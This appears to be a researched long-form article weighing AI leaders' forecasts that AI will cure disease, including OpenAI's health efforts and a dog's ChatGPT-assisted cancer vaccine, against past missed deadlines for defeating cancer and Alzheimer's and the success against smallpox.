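OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) makes a different case for building data centres. As AI gets cheaper and better, customers find more uses for it, and their payments help to show how much more the company should build. Altman said much the same in *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), an on-stage interview in which he called demand for cheap enough intelligence "effectively uncapped". This argument is stronger because it works even if AI never cures anything. It also means that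 if the data centres make money, that will be little evidence of whether he was right about cancer.

### What OpenAI has put into disease research

Altman told Swisher that health was probably among the top three uses of ChatGPT, but also that "we're not a health company". He did not know how many people worked on OpenAI's health team. Most of what he described was advice, such as explaining symptoms and medical records. Such advice can lead patients to a treatment sooner, but only if the treatment already exists.

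Most of the money for research comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation has committed $25 billion, less than half the price of the Barn, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the risks of AI. In March 2026 it announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in those two areas, as well as in jobs and community programmes.

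Jacob Trefethen, who came from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on disease. That work covers Alzheimer's, public scientific data, and deadly diseases that attract little funding, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. In April the foundation was completing more than $100 million in Alzheimer's grants to six research institutions, crypto.news reports. The US government spends nearly $4 billion a year on research into Alzheimer's and related dementias, so the grants are a useful but small addition.

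Some of the grants pay for mapping the disease and designing drugs with AI. Others pay for biomarkers, such as blood tests, which may matter most because they could let researchers run prevention trials without the long wait for symptoms. The grants are much too recent to have led to a treatment.

OpenAI's best-known result in biology comes from its work with Retro Biosciences. The two companies used a specialised model to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In August 2025 they reported that, in laboratory dishes, the redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times as much of certain early markers of that change as the originals did. Altman told Swisher that the project "pushed us years ahead in our research". He is not a neutral judge, because he runs OpenAI and, according to Contrary Research, was Retro's only angel investor as of May 2026. Retro began its first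 human trial in December 2025, testing a pill for Alzheimer's rather than the redesigned proteins.

### The dog with the cancer vaccine

In March 2026 Altman began telling a story that seemed to show the last step of the argument already happening. He told the podcaster Laurie Segall that his "coolest meeting" that week had been with a man who was not an expert but had used ChatGPT to make a vaccine for his dog's cancer. TechRadar quoted the remark in its headline, *'A guy who was not an expert...used ChatGPT to make a custom…'*.

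The man was Paul Conyngham, an Australian technology entrepreneur with experience in machine learning but no training in biology. Vets had given his dog, Rosie, months to live after surgery and chemotherapy failed to stop her mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. Conyngham began the project in November 2024, and Rosie's treatment started about a year later. Many people and several AI systems contributed to the project.

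| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that Conyngham have Rosie's DNA sequenced | ChatGPT |
| Sequencing her healthy and tumour DNA | A genomics centre at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) |
| Choosing which mutated proteins to target | Conyngham, with ChatGPT and AlphaFold |
| Producing the final vaccine design | Grok, a rival chatbot, according to Conyngham |
| Making the mRNA and packaging it | UNSW's RNA Institute, in under two months |
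| Giving the injections | A vet at the University of Queensland |

Accounts differ on who did the analysis. Roberts's *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer* credits Conyngham with identifying the targets, while Therapeutic Innovation Australia's *The story behind the headlines* (2026) credits the genomics centre with analysing the mutations. Both can be right if the centre found the mutations and he chose among them. Either way, the phrase "used ChatGPT to make" a vaccine omits most of the people involved in making it.

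Conyngham says Rosie's cancer shrank by about 75%. Within a month she went from struggling to walk to jumping a fence after a rabbit. But some cancer remained, and by April 2026 he had finished designing a second vaccine for it, according to Information Age. He told an Australian television programme that they had "developed a cure", but Fortune (2026) quotes him as being under "no illusion that this is a cure".

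It is not clear that the vaccine helped at all. Rosie was also taking a checkpoint inhibitor, an established type of drug that helps the immune system to recognise cancer cells. Egan Peltan, a chemical biologist and biotechnology founder, thinks this drug is the likeliest reason for her improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer story* (2026). Altman did not mention that possibility when he shared the story on X and wrote, "This should be a company." (Conyngham says a chatbot also pointed him to the drug, so AI may deserve some credit even if Peltan is right.)

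Suppose a third of dogs like Rosie improve on the drug alone and half improve on the drug plus a vaccine. One dog's improvement would then be only one and a half times as likely if the vaccine works as if it doesn't. Someone who thought the vaccine had a 50% chance of working should raise that to 60%. Even that is too much, because people are more likely to tell stories about dogs that recover. To find out whether the vaccine works, researchers would have to give the drug to a group of dogs, add the vaccine for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two halves.

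Even if the vaccine helped, the AI-designed part may not have mattered. Steven Lin, a cancer doctor in Texas, and his colleagues have found that ordinary Covid-19 mRNA vaccines can make tumours more sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors. Lin told Roberts that a personalised vaccine might still work better, and that he would like a bigger study.

The case does show that a determined person without a biology degree can use AI to learn enough to commission a personalised medicine. Lin called the speed "astounding". Peltan replies that scientists could have done all of it without ChatGPT, at a real cost of $20,000 to $50,000. He is probably right about what scientists could have done, but Conyngham was not a scientist.

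### One deadline, and what would meet it

By August 2026 Altman was mocking other people's promises of cures. A week after Amodei admitted that curing cancer had become a cliché, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that some people in AI were in effect offering a cure for all disease if the public gave up its say over the future. He called this "a terrible sales pitch" and parodied it as a speech addressed to "dear peasants". The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* treats this as a U-turn, which is only partly fair. Altman objected to the bargain and did not say that the cures would fail to come, but eleven weeks earlier, in Michigan, he had offered a data centre's neighbours who opposed it the hope that it would cure cancer.

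In the same interview, he said the industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining AI's benefits (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'*). The same month, he also conceded that people hate data centres (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Clearly, people hate data centers'*).

Most of Altman's statements about disease cannot turn out to be wrong, because he says only what AI might do, qualified by "one day", "maybe" or "very well". The main exception is his forecast to Abram, whose deadline is the end of 2035.

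Some versions of the 2035 forecast are much easier to meet than others. US regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, or 500 in ten years. If AI played a large part in a tenth of them, which seems quite likely, it would have helped to treat "a significant number" of diseases. Treating or mitigating "most diseases", the version Altman accepted from Swisher, is much harder if each named disease counts equally, because most of the thousands of rare diseases have no approved treatment. If diseases are weighted by the harm they do, doctors can already treat or mitigate most of them, at least to some degree.

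Curing a significant number of diseases by 2035 would be much harder. The recent US median from first human test to approval is 8.3 years. At that pace, a drug would have to enter trials by about September 2027 to be approved by the end of 2035, but the Barn is not due to start operating until early 2028.

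## Other deadlines for ending disease, and how the past ones came out

Governments and philanthropists set dates for ending major diseases long before AI companies did, and several of those dates have passed. The United States missed its targets for cancer and Alzheimer's by a wide margin, but the campaign against smallpox met its deadline almost exactly.

### The 1971 campaign against cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for another $100 million for "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer". He wanted the kind of concentrated effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon", according to the National Cancer Institute's page *National Cancer Act of 1971*. When he signed the act that December, he said Congress was "totally committed" to providing whatever funds were necessary, according to the institute. Nixon gave no date, but members of Congress had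 called in 1970 for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary.

He reasoned that money and organisation had solved two very hard problems and could solve a third. But the people who built the atomic bomb and the Moon rockets already knew most of the physics they needed. In 1971 nobody knew how a normal cell becomes cancerous. In 1976, the hoped-for year of cancer's conquest, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues published a large part of the answer, which is that healthy cells carry genes that can cause cancer when they change.

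The institute's annual budget rose from $227 million in 1971 to about $6 billion in 2019, according to *Progress Against Cancer Mortality*, which puts the total over those years at $137.8 billion. After inflation, it grew about fourfold.

The cancer death rate rose for two decades, even after adjusting for the ageing of the population. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that it rose from 249.3 per 100,000 in 1970 to 279.8 in 1990 among men, and from 163.0 in 1970 to 175.3 in 1991 among women. Much of the increase was lung cancer in people who had started smoking decades earlier, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the research. The rate then began to fall, and by 2019 it was 27% lower than in 1971. *The role of aging in cancer* cites much better treatments for melanoma and chronic myeloid leukaemia, but concludes that the overall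 effect on death rates is not "an unqualified success story".

### Ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015

In February 2003 the institute's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced a goal "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). In Miller's *2015* (2003), an interview that the institute published, he said doctors would eliminate many cancers and control the rest, so that people would live with cancer as they do with diabetes. He did not expect to eliminate cancer itself "in the foreseeable future". His goal was therefore more modest than Amodei's forecast that cancer will be a relic of the past, and he allowed slightly more time.

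He based the date on exponential growth in knowledge and technology. He compared cancer research to a penny that doubles every day, which is worth little after two weeks but more than $5 million after 30 days. Research, he said, was already past the second week. As evidence, he said the number of published cancer papers had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. That is about three and a half doublings in 32 years, which would turn a penny into about 12 cents. At the same pace, the number of papers would double only a little more than once before 2015.

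AI was already part of von Eschenbach's argument. He said researchers had used it, along with supercomputers, to find protein patterns that reveal early ovarian cancer. Statisticians later concluded that the patterns probably came from how laboratories had processed the samples, and the test never reached the market. Von Eschenbach also planned to let scientists test ideas on computer models of the networks inside cancer cells, much as Hassabis now hopes to do with a virtual cell.

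His confidence varied with the occasion. In August 2003, he described the goal in the National Cancer Institute's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003) as a call to do what was possible, "not a promise." Two months later, in a budget request, von Eschenbach (2003) wrote, "We will not fail!" The American Association for Cancer Research had supported him that summer, though The Cancer Letter's *AACR Thanks NCI For Funds, Provides Platform For Von Eschenbach's 2015 Goal* (2003) called the goal controversial and noted that the association had just thanked the institute for a $2 million subsidy.

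In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to reach the goal five years early, by 2010. The National Cancer Institute was then spending nearly $5 billion a year. In *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, its director asked for another $4.2 billion over five years, about 17% more, and warned that even this might not fully achieve the goal by 2010. Congress kept the budget at roughly $5 billion until 2015, so it shrank after inflation. Defenders of the goal can fairly say that nobody tried the full plan. But one part that did get money, a national computer network for sharing cancer data, cost more than $350 million and closed in 2012 after a critical review.

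The death rates below come from the National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2016* and, for 2023, from the National Cancer Institute.

| Year | Cancer deaths per 100,000 people, age-adjusted | Why the year matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 215.1 | Peak |
| 2003 | 190.9 | Von Eschenbach set the goal |
| 2015 | 158.7 | Deadline |
| 2023 | 141.8 | Latest figure |

The cancer death rate fell by 17% in the 12 years allowed for ending death from cancer, compared with 11% in the previous 12 years, so the goal failed despite faster progress. The number of deaths still rose because the population grew and aged. Von Eschenbach expected 570,280 Americans to die of cancer in 2005, and *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) projects 626,140 deaths for this year.

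*Cancer statistics, 2026* estimates that the falling death rate has averted 4.8 million cancer deaths since 1991, and attributes the decline mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The American Cancer Society notes that cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws helped reduce smoking, while screening and better treatment account for most of the fall in breast and colorectal cancer deaths. The exponential growth in laboratory knowledge that von Eschenbach cited therefore explains only part of the improvement.

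### Preventing and treating Alzheimer's by 2025

The first US national plan for Alzheimer's, published in May 2012, set out to "prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025". A January 2011 law had required the government to coordinate its research and speed up the development of treatments. Neergaard (2012), in *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025*, reported for the Associated Press that a draft released in January 2012 gave the date but no details of how to pay for the research.

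Within about three months of the plan's publication, the two most advanced antibodies against amyloid, bapineuzumab and solanezumab, failed in large trials. Congress still raised annual research spending from roughly $500 million in 2012 to nearly $4 billion, a much larger proportional increase than cancer research had received over a similar period.

The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) acknowledges that 2025 ended with the disease "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". The word "entirely" overstates the progress, since no drug prevents Alzheimer's and the two approved antibodies that clear amyloid only slow the decline. The update also restates the goal as preventing "or" effectively treating the disease, which would have been easier to meet than doing both. More than 7 million Americans now have Alzheimer's. The age-adjusted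 death rate from the disease rose from 23.8 per 100,000 in 2012 to 27.7 in 2023, partly because doctors named it on death certificates more often.

The research did produce useful results. US regulators cleared two blood tests for Alzheimer's in 2025, and geneticists have linked more than 80 regions of the genome to the disease. In 2024 Congress renewed the programme for another decade. Lamont and Okafor's *Approach for Updating National Plan 2026-2035* describes how the department is preparing the next plan, which will end in the same year as Hassabis's decade.

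### Why smallpox was different

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, told the World Health Organization's governing assembly that countries could eradicate smallpox within ten years. The assembly adopted the goal in 1959, but made little progress until it put more money into the programme in 1966. An intensified campaign began in 1967 with a new ten-year target. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, about ten months after the new deadline.

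A deadline for ending a disease can be met even when the people responsible for it have little evidence that it will be. D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who led the smallpox campaign, recalled in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that the ten-year plan was at first "little more than a theoretical hope". Progress in West Africa, which had some of the highest infection rates and weakest health services in the world, "stunned everyone". Between 1967 and 1973, the number of countries where smallpox was endemic fell from 31 to five, but Henderson's team did not become confident until 1975.

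But smallpox was an unusually easy disease to eradicate. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* explains that the virus infected only humans and did not stay dormant in people who had recovered. Health workers could recognise a case by sight and vaccinate everyone nearby. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection, and a mark on the skin showed whether it had worked.

Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796, so by 1967 the main scientific discovery was 171 years old. Research still contributed vaccines that survived heat, better instruments for giving them, and evidence on how best to contain outbreaks, according to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*. These advances helped to deliver a method of prevention that already existed, and there is no comparable method for Alzheimer's, heart disease or mental illness.

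A good vaccine does not guarantee that a disease will be eradicated on time. In 1988 the same assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000, but the virus still spreads in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so health workers cannot spot most of the people spreading the virus.

### Chan and Zuckerberg's pledge

In September 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and his wife, the paediatrician Priscilla Chan, set the goal of helping scientists "cure, prevent or manage all diseases within our children's lifetime". They promised $3 billion over ten years, including $600 million for a research centre called the Biohub. The word "manage" makes the goal much easier than ending all disease, because a disease that patients control with daily tablets would count.

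In *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases*, Zuckerberg gave two reasons for optimism. The first was that life expectancy had been rising by three months a year, which would take the average to about 100 by the end of the century. That rise has not continued so far in the United States, where life expectancy was about 79 in 2016 and, after a steep fall during the pandemic, about 79 again in 2024. His second reason was that most scientific breakthroughs had followed the invention of new tools, such as the microscope, so he would pay engineers and scientists to build more of them. Amodei made a similar argument eight years later.

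The couple usually gave the end of the century as their date. In a 2021 interview with Eric Topol, the cardiologist who later called Amodei's timeline impossible, one of them said "maybe 2050 is too ambitious" (Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, 2021). Chan (2024) still gave the date as "the end of the century".

In November 2025, Zuckerberg and Chan wrote in *An update from our founders* that with advances in AI, success "may be possible much sooner" than the end of the century, but they gave no new date. They also recalled their original goal as to "cure or prevent" all diseases, leaving out "manage". If they meant to drop that word, they also made the goal harder.

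At the launch event, Zuckerberg said biologists found the goal wildly ambitious, while AI researchers asked why he thought it would take decades. He added that "the AI folks are gradually winning", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025). He was describing whom he found persuasive, and no results against any disease yet supported the AI researchers' view.

Biohub is now the couple's main philanthropic project. They have spent about $4 billion on science and other causes and plan to spend up to $10 billion more over the next decade, according to Portside's *How Tech Billionaires Are Disrupting Biomedical Science* (2026), a feature reprinted from *Nature*. Biohub has taken over EvolutionaryScale, a company that built AI models of proteins, and, like Hassabis, is working towards a virtual cell.

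The main obstacle is data, as McCarty argued in his reply to Amodei. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, says existing collections cover hundreds of millions of cells, but accurate models may need billions or even trillions (朱, 2026, *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸*). Most existing data describe cells as they are, but the models need to learn how cells change when someone interferes with them. Biohub is therefore paying for microscopes that can image billions of cells in living tissue, methods that show the inside of a cell in near-atomic detail, and tools that alter cells in many ways.

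In October 2026 Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced that partners had committed $1.8 billion to this work.

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million |
| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years |
| National Institutes of Health | Data from more than $500 million of past federal spending |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together |

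More than a quarter of the total is therefore money that the government had already spent. The data will be open to everyone, but commercial partners get a year's exclusive use of what they help produce.

Biohub hopes to have its first large new datasets in about a year and models with strong predictive power within five. If a drug company used such a model to find a target in 2031 and started a human trial the same year, the drug would reach the market in about 2039 at the recent median pace. That is well within the century Chan and Zuckerberg allowed but later than the decade Hassabis predicted. Hassabis founded two of the companies paying for the data. Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic said in the announcement that no single organisation could produce enough data today.

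### Other forecasts and dissent within AI

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has been predicting when new technologies will arrive since the 1980s, goes further than any of the company heads. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects the most health-conscious people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, after which medicine would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passed. In talks in the late 2000s he said this point was about 15 years away, so he has since postponed it by several years.

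Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, told Reuters in November 2025 that he could see "medical superintelligence" arriving within two to three years. He was talking mainly about diagnosis, which can happen much sooner than cures because it needs no new drugs. Aravind Srinivas, who heads the AI search company Perplexity, responded to Hassabis's forecast by calling him a genius who deserved "all resources in the world", Business Today reported. Srinivas gave no date or reasoning of his own.

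In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, criticised Amodei's idea of a compressed century. He argued that AI models answer questions well, like excellent students, but that breakthroughs come from people who doubt what everyone else believes. The enzyme system that Claude found is weak evidence against his view, because nobody had asked Claude to look for unusual repeats. A month later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even very capable AI would take decades to change most fields, because institutions adapt slowly. Medicine, with its trials and regulators, is one of the best examples.

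### Which causes of delay AI could remove

Past failures count against a new deadline only if the same things are still slowing research down. Amodei theorizes that the main shortage was of exceptional researchers. If he is right, the earlier deadlines were likely to be missed without powerful AI, because Nixon and von Eschenbach could pay for more scientists but not for millions of better ones.

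But von Eschenbach also thought that things had changed. He admitted that the 1971 goal had turned out to be "really just a dream" because cancer was more complex than anyone had realised, but argued that new knowledge and technology had overcome the problem. AI may indeed have changed things, but the confidence of the people in charge is poor evidence of that. Looking at the causes of delay one by one is more useful, and von Eschenbach listed six in August 2003.

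| What slowed cancer research in 2003 | What AI could do about it |
|---|---|
| Poor understanding of what causes cancer | Analyse the evidence much faster, though studies that follow people for decades would still take decades |
| Poor understanding of the networks in and around cancer cells | Possibly a great deal, if virtual cells work |
| Proven methods not reaching everyone | Little, since this depends mostly on money, staff and insurance |
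| An inefficient system of clinical trials | Speed up planning, recruitment and reports, but not the wait for results |
| Shortage of tissue samples | Little directly, though better models might need fewer |
| Data in incompatible formats | Most of it |

AI has the most to offer where the problem is a lack of understanding or information, and Alzheimer's may be the best example. Researchers and drug companies spent decades and billions of dollars on amyloid, and critics have long complained that this crowded out other ideas. An AI system that weighed all the evidence, unaffected by career interests, might have recommended testing a wider range of ideas sooner. But researchers learned how little clearing amyloid helps patients largely from trials that took years, and an AI system would have needed at least some of the same trials.

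AI has much less to offer in delivering existing care. Von Eschenbach wrote in 2005 that applying existing knowledge to every cancer patient would immediately improve survival, which required no new discovery. AI could help people quit smoking or help clinics find patients who have missed a screening, but the gains would be modest compared with those from a new kind of medicine.

To cut the US cancer death rate by 95% in ten years, as Amodei's 2024 essay envisaged at its slower pace, the rate would have to fall by about 26% every year. From 2019 to 2023 it fell by 1.5% a year, according to the National Cancer Institute. Death rates fell fastest for myeloma, a blood cancer, at 3.7% a year, followed by lung cancer at 3.6%, and hardly changed for pancreatic cancer. New drugs take time to arrive, so a 26% fall in the first year is unlikely, and a slower start would require steeper falls later.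 If the overall rate kept falling by 1.5% a year for the first five years, it would then have to fall by about 44% a year for the next five.
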